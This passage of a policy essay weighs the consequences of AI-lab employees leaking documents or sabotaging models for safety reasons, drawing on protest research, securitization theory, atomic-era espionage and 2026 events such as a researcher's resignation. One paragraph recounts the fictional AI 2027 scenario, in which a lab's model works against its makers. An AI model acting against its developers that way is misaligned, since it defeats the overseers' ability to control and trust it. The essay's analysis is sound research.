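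Police and prosecutors would also take over the search for connections, and they can get warrants for private messages, while Coxon's critics had to rely on grant databases and the times of posts on X. The ten or so people in Coxon's group chat interested political reporters, but if he had committed sabotage, investigators would want to know what each of them knew beforehand, and several might need lawyers. Even if they were all innocent, their names could be tied to a criminal case about AI safety for a year.

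A prosecution also keeps the subject in the news. The arrest, charges, trial and sentence each produce headlines about a crime rather than the danger the insider wanted to publicize.

One advantage leakers have over saboteurs is that readers can judge a genuine document without trusting whoever leaked it. Sabotage reveals nothing, so the public can judge only by the saboteur's character. The strongest argument against Coxon was that he had brought no documents, and a genuine one would have answered it. Critics would still attack the leaker, as Facebook's executives did when they accused Frances Haugen of cherry-picking, but they would also have to explain the document.

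### Threats and attacks by outsiders

The closest thing to a test of these expectations comes from people who never worked at a lab.

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after it learned of a threat from a man who had helped found Stop AI, a small protest group that had blocked the company's entrances. WIRED reported that OpenAI also advised employees to remove their badges when they left and to avoid wearing its logo. Stop AI said the man had assaulted another member in a dispute over the group's money and had made statements suggesting he no longer believed in nonviolence. The group expelled him and warned the police and the AI companies. No resulting attack has been publicly reported.

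A more serious attack followed in April 2026, when someone threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old Texan. They said he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down, and that he was carrying a document that warned AI would wipe out humanity and advocated killing the people who run AI companies. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful models, condemned the attack. It acknowledged that the suspect had been on its public chat server but said he had no role in the organisation. Altman asked people on all sides to tone down their language and tactics.

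Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that several people associated with Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by the AI industry, blamed inflammatory language about AI for the attacks on Altman. The people whose language they blamed had mostly written books, papers and posts.

The same article reports that the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs an industry watchdog, connected Build American AI, the fund's sister nonprofit, to two X accounts that posed as enemies, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". "John Doomer" posed as an AI safety extremist, and two weeks before the attack on Altman it posted a picture of an assault rifle in response to a warning about AI. Obsolete's writer is a critic of the industry, and a contractor may have run the accounts without clear instructions. Still, if the finding is right, somebody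 working for opponents of regulation thought it was worth inventing a violent-sounding safety movement, which suggests that professionals in this field expect extremism to hurt the moderates.

### What experiments say about radicals and moderates

Social scientists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's radicals change support for its moderates. Radicals may reduce that support by discrediting everyone who shares their cause, or increase it by making the moderates look reasonable.

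The best-known evidence that extreme protest tactics harm a movement comes from six experiments published in 2020 by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff. Participants read about or watched either mild or extreme protests, for causes that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. The extreme protests included activists blocking a highway or vandalising property. Participants consistently gave less support to movements that used extreme tactics. In five of the six experiments they also became less favourable to the cause itself, largely regardless of their earlier politics. The researchers attributed the effect to reduced identification with the protesters. They found that participants judged the extreme tactics immoral, felt less connected to the protesters, and saw them as less like themselves.

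Two years later Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested how a movement's radicals affect support for its moderates. They ran two experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Everyone read about the same moderate group. Some also read about a second group in the movement that used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, while others read about one that didn't. The moderate group got more support when the other group's tactics were radical, because it looked less extreme by contrast. A radical agenda without radical tactics didn't have this effect.

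In 2024, Markus Ostarek and colleagues reported a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after a week in November 2022 when the climate group Just Stop Oil repeatedly stopped traffic on the M25, the motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, an older and more conventional environmental group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose slightly, from 50.3% to 52.9%. The study had no comparison group of people whom the protest hadn't reached, so other news that week may explain some of the change.

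In a 2020 study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, Omar Wasow found that counties near nonviolent protests later gave Democratic presidential candidates about 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points more of the vote. Violence by protesters moved news coverage and political speech towards crime and control. To test whether violence also changed votes, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, when riots followed the murder of Martin Luther King. Rain keeps people indoors but shouldn't otherwise affect how they vote seven months later, so places where it rained show roughly what would have happened with less rioting. He estimated that the violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, perhaps enough to decide that year's presidential election.

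That range is wide, and other researchers have questioned using rainfall as a tool because weather affects many things besides protest. The effect doesn't always go in the same direction either. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found in 2019 that after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, voters in the area became more willing to spend on public schools.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured support for different groups. Feinberg et al. asked about the movement that had used the extreme tactics, while Simpson et al. and Ostarek et al. asked about a separate group that hadn't. Extreme tactics can therefore reduce support for the radicals who use them while increasing support for more moderate groups.

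Tactics matter too, but violence by radicals does not always hurt moderates. Just Stop Oil delayed drivers and its members let the police arrest them in public, while the riots of 1968 left people dead and neighbourhoods burnt. The moderates in the 2022 experiments gained even when the radicals were violent. The target may explain part of the difference between the riots and the experiments. A voter who fears that a riot could reach his own street has a stronger reason to want order than a participant who reads a few paragraphs about activists and a laboratory.

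The most important condition is probably that people can tell the two groups apart. The experiments named and described each group, and nobody was paid to persuade participants that the moderate group secretly ran the radical one. Friends of the Earth has had its own name and reputation in Britain since the 1970s. White voters who saw riots on television in 1968 had no such help telling the groups apart, and many politicians readily treated civil rights and disorder as one subject.

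### When the radical is an employee acting in secret

A saboteur inside a lab would meet few of the conditions under which radicals help moderates. He has no public affiliation or separate organisation to distinguish him from moderates. The moderates closest to him are the lab's other safety staff, who hold similar opinions, use the same systems and probably know him personally. Someone who learns that one of them was a saboteur has no obvious way to tell which of the others are not saboteurs.

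Secrecy makes this worse because people have to guess at the size of the group behind a covert act, whereas a protester on a motorway shows who he is and how many others came with him. Someone already inclined to see a coordinated plot in Coxon's resignation, which he announced under his own name, would find it much easier to see one in an anonymous act of damage.

The American environmental movement offers a rough analogy. From the 1990s, secret cells calling themselves the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front burned buildings and damaged laboratories. In 2005 an FBI official told a Senate committee that animal rights and environmental extremists were one of the country's most serious domestic terrorism threats and had claimed more than 1,200 criminal incidents since 1990. Senators at the hearing also discussed PETA, a large, legal animal rights organisation that had given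 $1,500 to the Earth Liberation Front in 2001. In 2006 Congress passed a tougher law against interfering with businesses that use animals, which civil liberties groups feared would deter lawful protest. Because the cells had no public membership, lawful groups couldn't easily prove they weren't connected to them. But it took hundreds of crimes over many years to produce that reaction, and a single incident at an AI lab might produce a much smaller one.

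The flank studies also all measured the opinions of ordinary people, while the reactions that would hurt safety work soonest would come from a few hundred managers, security officers and officials, who decide what evaluators may see and whom to hire. A modest rise in public sympathy for PauseAI wouldn't reassure them. It could affect legislation, though, and the studies leave room for a good outcome there, most plausibly after a leak whose author comes forward, breaks no other law and looks clearly different from the established groups.

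### Whether condemnation limits the damage

Safety groups can't prevent a stranger's leak or sabotage, but they can condemn it, and the research gives some reason to think this would help. Moderates in the experiments gained support because people saw them as different from the radicals, and condemning the act publicly draws attention to that difference. None of the four main studies tested condemnation itself, so this is an inference.

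Condemnation works best when it requires a sacrifice or when others can check it. In 2025, Stop AI expelled a founder and reported him to the police and to the companies it was protesting against, which is hard to dismiss as public relations. But a group can only do this if it knows who is dangerous, and an advocacy group would rarely know about a lab employee planning to act alone. It could only condemn the act afterward and point to anything it had already said about such acts. Its condemnation would be more credible if it had argued against sabotage for years than if it first objected after the arrest.

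A lab's safety staff most need to distance themselves from a saboteur, but they are in the worst position to do so. Outsiders may assume the company told them to condemn him, and colleagues may suspect them of sympathy if they say nothing. Outside groups can speak more freely, but each statement also links them to the incident, as PauseAI found when it had to explain its chat server.

Leaks call for a different response from sabotage. If an employee gives a newspaper a genuine test result showing that a model is dangerous, a safety group that denounces the leaker and ignores the result puts its reputation ahead of the public interest. The group could instead say that it had no part in the leak and would have preferred that the employee go to a regulator, and then discuss what the result means. Critics would accuse it, with some justification, of welcoming stolen information, and it couldn't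 firmly condemn a leak it intended to use.

Opponents can also argue that people who believe AI will kill everyone must be insincere or merely tactical when they object to sabotage. No statement fully answers this, and one that only expresses horror at violence leaves the suspicion in place. Groups do better when they also explain why the act was wrong even given their own view of the danger: it injures or frightens people who have done nothing illegal, another lab can carry on with the same work, and the saboteur's colleagues lose the trust they need to stop the next dangerous model. Some people will still not believe them, particularly those who already thought the movement was a front, and they are unlikely to see the explanation in the outlets they read.

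## Treatment of AI labs as a national security matter

A government can treat an insider's leak or sabotage as a danger to the country, whether or not the insider spoke for a movement and whatever the public thinks of AI safety. Labs might then have to follow rules that officials wrote to stop foreign spies, and an employee who talks to a journalist might face prison instead of dismissal.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

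Political scientists call this process securitization. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out the standard account. It argues that calling something a security threat has consequences of its own, whether or not the thing is very dangerous. Someone with authority makes a "securitizing move" by declaring that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable. The issue is securitized only if the relevant audience accepts this claim. The speaker can then break rules that would normally apply, for example by imposing secrecy or suspending ordinary rights.

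Applied to an AI lab, the steps might look like this:

| Step | After a leak | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Someone declares a threat | The lab's executives or intelligence officials | The FBI or the White House, perhaps before anyone knows who did it |
| They say what is in danger | The country's technical lead, if rivals can use the documents | The lead, and any government systems that rely on the model |
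| An audience accepts the claim | Lab executives, Congress, judges | The same people, who would probably need less persuading |
| Exceptional measures follow | Classified research, prosecution of sources | Security clearances, federal officers inside labs |

Sabotage is probably more likely than a leak to get AI labs treated as a national security matter. Buzan and his colleagues observed that people are more likely to accept a claim that something is a security threat when it resembles something they already fear. Damage to an American lab looks like the work of a hostile state, and investigators may need weeks to rule that out. A leak to a newspaper looks more like a domestic dispute, unless the documents describe something another country could copy.

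If officials say that the national lead in AI is in danger, an insider's motive matters less than he might hope, because leaks or sabotage motivated by safety can damage that lead as much as those done for money.

People who warn about AI make a claim with the same structure, that humanity's survival is in danger and governments should take exceptional steps, such as banning the training of more powerful models. Safety-motivated leakers and saboteurs want the public to accept this claim, but their acts also help officials argue that they are the threat. Officials could use either claim to justify state control of the labs, whether to restrict AI development or to protect it.

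Later scholars, including Thierry Balzacq, complained that the theory was vague about who the audience is. This matters here because officials may not need to persuade voters. If they persuade the executives of three or four labs, those labs can adopt government vetting without a vote in Congress.

### The arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan

The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October 2026. By then, OpenAI had already dismissed its three safety researchers. Alfozan is accused of eavesdropping, which has not been proven. Nobody alleges a safety motive, but the announcement shows how officials talk about an insider at a lab.

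Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had joined the company in July 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September, and OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Alfozan first appeared in court on 13 October and has pleaded not guilty.

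Prosecutors charged him only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, but the officials who announced the arrest presented the case as a much larger matter. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it showed why winning the "super intelligence race" was "a national security prerogative". FBI director Kash Patel said protecting this technology was among "our highest counterintelligence priorities". Craig Missakian, the US attorney for the district, promised to prosecute "those who seek to steal our technology", though the man was not charged with theft.

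OpenAI similarly described protecting its technology as "a matter of national importance" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. It said it had no sign that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Goswami (2026), in *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*, points out that the authorities have pursued startup espionage over much less, but sees the speed and publicity of the FBI's response as a sign of how high the stakes have become for the government and the labs.

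Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, objected to how officials had presented the case. He said that prosecutors had charged Alfozan under a recording law, not with acting as a foreign agent, and that people should not make assumptions about Alfozan because he is Saudi, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

In a filing on 18 October, prosecutors called the case of Saudi engineer Alfozan a national security concern and said more serious charges might follow. According to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, they wrote that he might have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They cited messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family tried to recruit him for an AI project. Judge Alex Tse kept him in jail because he might flee. A grand jury indicted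 him on 27 October, according to World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*, but still only for intercepting conversations.

The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) describes a 23 November filing in which prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer. They wrote that dozens came from meetings or conversations at OpenAI that September, and that many of these included discussion of possible trade secrets. Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia.

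A week before the next hearing, prosecutors conceded that they knew of no evidence linking Alfozan to spying, trade-secret theft or work for another country's government. On 24 November Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer, so he may face more charges. The trial is set for 20 January.

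Officials made what the 1998 theory calls a securitizing move, but the prosecution followed ordinary rules. A grand jury used an ordinary criminal law, and a judge examined the evidence and declined to treat the defendant as a spy. Six weeks passed between Clayton's statement and the judge's remark. After an act of sabotage, labs and agencies could introduce a lot of vetting in that long, and they might well keep it even if the culprit turned out to be a worried engineer rather than a spy.

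### Officials already suspected lab staff

In March 2024, President Biden's Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for companies in China. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said he had taken more than 500 confidential files and spoke of AI's risks to national security. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. Officials of both parties had therefore linked insiders at AI companies to foreign threats well before the arrest at OpenAI, and a safety-motivated act would add to their existing suspicion.

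The firebombing of Sam Altman's house gives some idea of how federal authorities would respond to physical damage, though the suspect was an outsider. Prosecutors charged him with attempted destruction of property by explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). An FBI official quoted in HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home* spoke of threats to "our nation's innovation leaders" and promised to meet "acts of destruction aimed at the tech sector" with "the full force of law enforcement", but the charges were ordinary ones. Prosecutors would probably not need a new law to punish a saboteur severely.

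Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, which the law he used defines as the possibility that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. Anthropic sued, and in a brief that March the government's lawyers defended Hegseth's view that Anthropic staff might carry out such sabotage or subversion. They also argued that the company could disable or alter its model during a military operation if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's red lines.

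Anthropic replied that it had no way to switch off or change a model the military was already running. Judge Rita Lin suspended the designation later that month, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public position. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a similar designation made under another law.

The government's argument was a prediction based on Anthropic's stated principles and did not depend on any actual sabotage by an employee. If an Anthropic employee sabotaged a model for reasons of conscience, government lawyers would have the example they lacked in March. The company would then find it harder to refuse military uses that its safety staff consider dangerous.

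### Why three atomic spies acted

Atomic weapons are the usual precedent for state control of a dangerous technology. Some of the physicists who passed bomb secrets to a foreign government said they did it to make the world safer. A safety-motivated leaker presumably would not go to a foreign government, so the comparison is mainly useful for showing how the authorities reacted.

Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled the Nazis, began passing secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941 while working on Britain's atomic bomb project. He later moved to Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb, and in 1945 he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium weapon. When he confessed in January 1950, he said he had completely trusted Soviet policy and had believed the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union fight each other to the death. By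 then he had come to doubt Soviet policy.

Theodore Hall's motive was closer to safety. He was about 19 and working at Los Alamos when he approached Soviet agents in 1944. More than 50 years later, he said he had worried about an American monopoly on atomic weapons, especially if a depression followed the war. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but the government never charged him, partly because the evidence came from decoded Soviet cables that it wanted to keep secret.

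Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb project in Canada, told investigators in 1946 that he had wanted to contribute to "the safety of mankind". A British judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

All three explained themselves only after investigators had identified them, so their accounts may be self-serving. But Hall and Nunn May show that someone can sincerely want to reduce a danger and still be considered a spy, both in law and in public memory.

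### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Nunn May's case contributed to the first big reaction. Fuchs and Hall played no part in it because American officials did not yet know what they had done. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk, defected in Ottawa in September 1945 and exposed a spy ring that included Nunn May. The news became public in February 1946, while a Senate committee was working on a law to govern atomic energy. Senator Brien McMahon's original bill had a section on the dissemination of information, which became a section on the control of information in the Act that President Truman signed that August.

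The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave the government a monopoly on the material for bombs. It also created a category of secret called restricted data, which covered information about atomic weapons whether or not a government scientist had produced it. The FBI had to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of people who would have access to this data. Anyone who passed it on intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

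Congress would have passed strict secrecy rules even without the spies. A rival bill that the War Department supported in October 1945, months before news of the spy ring came from Canada, already had heavy penalties for security breaches. The historian Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021) traces much of American nuclear secrecy to the habits of the wartime project. The spy ring probably made the law harsher and weakened the scientists who wanted more openness.

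The new secrecy also cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. The British government decided in 1947 to make its own and tested one in 1952. It might have wanted one anyway, but losing American cooperation gave it another reason.

### Loyalty investigations of scientists

In 1947 Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees. The next year a House committee called the physicist Edward Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Nobody showed that Condon had leaked anything. He had supported civilian control of atomic energy and scientific contact with other countries, including the Soviet Union. Jessica Wang's *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999) describes how investigations like this one discouraged scientists from open political campaigning.

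J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, is the closest case to the position of safety staff. In October 1949 he chaired a group of scientific advisers who recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 a security board found that he was loyal but included his conduct over the hydrogen bomb among its reasons for denying him a clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission then revoked his clearance by four votes to one. It said it was not punishing him for his opinions, and it did have other grounds, because he had been friends with communists and had lied to security officers. The US government voided the decision in 2022.

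Oppenheimer gave his advice through the proper channel, to the people who had asked for it. Because he needed a clearance to take part, his opponents could use a security hearing to exclude him from the debate. A lab employee who advised against training a particular model might face the same tactic if her job depended on a clearance, particularly after a colleague with similar views had committed sabotage.

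### The hydrogen bomb decisions of early 1950

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. Historians generally attribute his decision to the Soviet test, pressure from the military and Congress, and fear of falling behind. Fuchs had confessed a week before the order, but according to most accounts Truman learned of the confession only after he had made the decision.

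Fuchs had more influence on the next decision. British police arrested him on 2 February. He had taken part in discussions of the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos, so American planners had to assume that the Soviets knew what he knew. Within weeks a military memorandum suggested that the Soviets might already be producing a hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for an all-out programme, and on 10 March Truman approved plans for an accelerated one. In fact the Soviets were years away from a comparable bomb.

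Fuchs and Hall may also have had an indirect effect by bringing forward the first Soviet test, the event that most alarmed Washington. David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet project one or two years. The US would probably still have built the hydrogen bomb if the Soviets had tested their first weapon in 1951. People sympathetic to Hall argue that the early Soviet bomb discouraged the US from using its own again, for example in Korea, but nobody can prove this or rule it out.

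The loyalty investigations had several causes too. Truman's loyalty programme was almost three years old when Fuchs was arrested. Communists had taken power in China in October 1949, and Senator Joseph McCarthy began his campaign against alleged communists in government a week after the arrest.

The spies seem mainly to have affected the timing and severity of these reactions. The conflict with the Soviet Union would have produced most of them anyway. Rivalry with China could play the same role for AI, in which case a leak or sabotage would bring forward controls that officials already wanted. Those controls could still do much harm, because rules written during a scare may be worse than rules written a year later.

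### Vetting and clearances

Security specialists were proposing government vetting for AI staff before any confirmed case of safety-motivated sabotage. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked a strategy for deterring foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important area. The agenda also proposes that government share classified threat intelligence with labs, and it recommends adapting personnel vetting to cover access to sensitive AI capabilities. Vetting was not among the ten areas participants rated most important.

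Some of the contributors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to labs, and they disclose that the company might profit if labs and governments followed the advice. Another contributor, Buck Shlegeris, works at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, so people who want stronger security aren't necessarily hostile to safety researchers.

A security clearance goes further than a company's background check. Government investigators look into an applicant's finances, foreign contacts, drug use and past conduct, and an agency then decides whether to grant the clearance. Applicants normally have to be US citizens. This requirement would be a serious problem for the labs. The US think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 about 38% of top AI researchers at US institutions came from China and 37% from the United States.

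Labs could limit clearances to the people who handle model weights or work on military contracts. Safety staff who were denied a clearance or waited months for one would then lose access to those projects, as they do when a company restricts access itself. But a manager who restricted access can restore it when an investigation needs another person, whereas she can't grant a clearance.

An employee would also have fewer ways to challenge a clearance decision. In 1988 the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* that an outside board could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance, and courts have mostly stayed out of such disputes since. A 2012 presidential directive forbids agencies from using clearances to punish employees for protected disclosures, but it relies on review within the executive branch. If OpenAI's three researchers had lost clearances instead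 of jobs, they would probably have found it even harder to learn what they had done wrong.

Security clearances might not stop a safety-motivated insider. Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden both had them. Investigators can find debts and undisclosed foreign contacts, but they can't easily predict whether an employee with a clean record will later leak information or sabotage work after seeing an alarming test result.

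### What the state might do with control

An insider who wants AI development to slow down might welcome state control, even if it arrived as backlash, because better security could make slowing down easier. Suppose an American lab is eight months ahead of its nearest foreign rival and needs five months to fix a dangerous flaw. It can stop work, fix the flaw and stay ahead. If the rival steals the model and cuts the lead to two months, the same pause puts the American lab three months behind, and its executives will be tempted to skip the pause.

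A government could also stop all its labs at once, which none of them can do alone. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests from late 1958 until the Soviets resumed in 1961, and in 1963 they agreed to ban all but underground tests. They could make and break these commitments because they owned the bombs. Competing companies would have found it much harder, and each would have worried that its shareholders would sue if it gave up a lead.

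But a government that takes over because it fears losing a race is likely to use its new powers to win. Clayton responded to the arrest at OpenAI by stressing the importance of winning. The Los Angeles Times notes that the administration has rejected calls to regulate AI on the grounds that rules would hurt growth and competition. Sabotage meant to slow a lab would be unlikely to persuade such officials to slow it further. They would more likely protect the work from anyone who might interfere, including the safety staff.

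Different officials might make different choices, and a law passed under this administration would remain in force under the next. Some people in AI safety think government control is inevitable once models become powerful enough. On that view, officials' beliefs about the danger when they take over matter most. Officials would come to distrust executives after a scandal about a reckless lab, but worried researchers after an act of sabotage.

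The effect of secrecy on the race is harder to predict. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model in which several teams race to build powerful AI and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. Teams took more risk when they knew more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. This suggests that secrecy could make a race safer. The planners of 1950, however, knew little about the Soviet hydrogen bomb and assumed the worst. An intelligence agency estimating a Chinese lab's progress has an incentive to do the same, because critics would forgive it much more readily for overestimating a rival than for missing a breakthrough.

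### Criminal penalties for disclosure and sabotage

If the government classified a lab's confidential information, an employee who leaked it could face up to ten years in prison for each count under the Espionage Act. Courts have not let defendants argue that their disclosure served the public. In 2018 Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency, received more than five years in prison for sending one classified report to a news site.

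Cleared employees may still take a concern to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, which is more than some AI employees can count on now. But an employee who described a classified model to METR might commit a crime unless METR's staff had clearances and authorization to receive the information. The FBI could then investigate the kind of contact that OpenAI called a breach of trust.

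Secrecy rules can also apply to people who have never worked for the government. In 1979 the government obtained a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. If Congress created a category of restricted data for AI, a university researcher who independently discovered that a certain design is hard to monitor might need permission to warn anyone.

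The nearest precedent for saboteurs may be a break-in at the Oak Ridge uranium plant in Tennessee. In July 2012 three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and painted slogans on a building. A jury convicted them under a law against sabotaging the national defence. They had spent about two years in prison by 2015, when an appeals court overturned the sabotage convictions because it found no proof that they had intended to interfere with the national defence.

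Several AI labs now sell models to the military, so a prosecutor could try to use the law applied to the uranium plant activists against an employee who wrecked a model intended for military use. Like the activists, the employee might say that she had acted from conscience and meant her country no harm. Her defence would be weaker than theirs, though, because she would have set out to stop the work, whereas they had only protested.

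## Whether dramatic acts bring scrutiny

An employee who expects to lose her job or go to prison may still think a dramatic act is worth it. If the act persuaded Congress to pass a strong safety law, she might accept her lab becoming more secretive and some of her colleagues coming under suspicion. Whether she is right depends on how often such acts bring scrutiny and whether it lasts long enough to change anything.

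### The case for a dramatic act

Lab employees know things that outsiders can't find out, because they use models months before release and see which warnings managers overrule. No journalist or regulator could have given the warning that two OpenAI employees gave executives before the Hugging Face break-in. If managers ignore an employee's warning, the danger may stay hidden unless she tells someone outside the lab.

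People also have more reason to believe a warning when the speaker sacrifices something to give it. To use invented figures, suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a researcher sincerely fears a catastrophe. If a warning requires no sacrifice, perhaps 50% of sincere researchers and 40% of insincere ones would give one, so hearing it raises the chance only to 24%. If it means giving up a fortune in shares, perhaps 5% of sincere researchers would still do it but only 0.5% of insincere ones, and the chance rises to 71%. The sacrifice shows only that the speaker believes the warning, so a saboteur who goes to prison may be sincere and still be wrong about the danger.

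Attention matters because Congress can deal with only a few subjects at once. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that big policy changes tend to come in short periods, which he called policy windows, when people recognise a problem, a workable proposal is ready and the politics are favourable. A dramatic act can make people recognise a problem almost overnight, but it does much less to produce a proposal or a majority.

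In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, a leak brings government oversight but does not ensure a good decision. An insider leaks a memo to The New York Times with evidence that the leading lab's newest model is working against its makers. The public is furious, and the government sets up a committee to oversee the lab. In one of the story's two endings, the committee slows the work down. In the other, it votes narrowly to continue, and humanity dies out.

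### What Coxon said and how senators reacted

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 is the best recent test of whether attention leads to action, though it was lawful and he leaked nothing. His thread on X made a more careful argument than the headlines about extinction suggested. As Stanciuc points out, Coxon thought the labs' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure they were under, not that it was fake.

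Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish news report, reproduces much of the thread. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how serious the risks were. People at Anthropic understood the risks, but they expected every rival to be irresponsible and so felt they had to get there first. He thought no private company should take that gamble on everyone's behalf. He wanted the labs to agree on a pace, and said preventing a global race might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

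His inside knowledge was mostly of OpenAI, where he had worked until July, so it mattered that longer-serving people at Anthropic agreed with him. Evan Hubinger agreed publicly, and Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced models, wrote that concern tends to increase with seniority.

IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reports that the thread had nearly 76 million views within hours. The next day Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said on the talk show "The View" that he had read all of it and found it "highly concerning". Bernie Sanders, on the left, repeated his call to ban superintelligent AI. Cruz's reaction is more surprising, because he had spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI.

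For a few days a law looked possible. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Cruz was negotiating with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), they were discussing whether to require developers to take reasonable care to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof and sent in government auditors. They were also considering limits on state laws and a way to block unsafe models through the courts.

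The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claimed that Coxon had united the three senators behind one piece of legislation, which a decade of hearings had not done. But the senators were still negotiating and had not agreed on a bill.

### What happened to the bills

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and the heads of several rival labs agreed with him. President Trump responded two days later by calling the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) also reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. The House was a week from adjourning until after the midterm elections.

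On 16 September, eight days after the resignation, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the window for action before the elections "essentially shut". By the end of the month the Senate talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said the two parties still didn't agree on the bill. His committee could not take it up until the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

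Coxon did testify, but to the New York City Council, whose speaker, Julie Menin, invited him to a hearing on 5 October. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* quotes him as saying, "We do not know how to control any AI system yet." The council was considering a way to shut down rogue AI systems. Coxon thought this might help in the short term but was no substitute for slowing development. Another proposal would give whistleblowers a share of any fines the city collected for violations they reported.

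OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. The New York City Council has little power over how labs train their models, but it got company officials to answer questions in public within a month of the resignation. Menin gave insiders much of the credit. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) quotes her saying that whistleblowers "are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI".

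In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. Many may therefore have been thinking about electricity bills, and the poll doesn't measure how many remembered Coxon.

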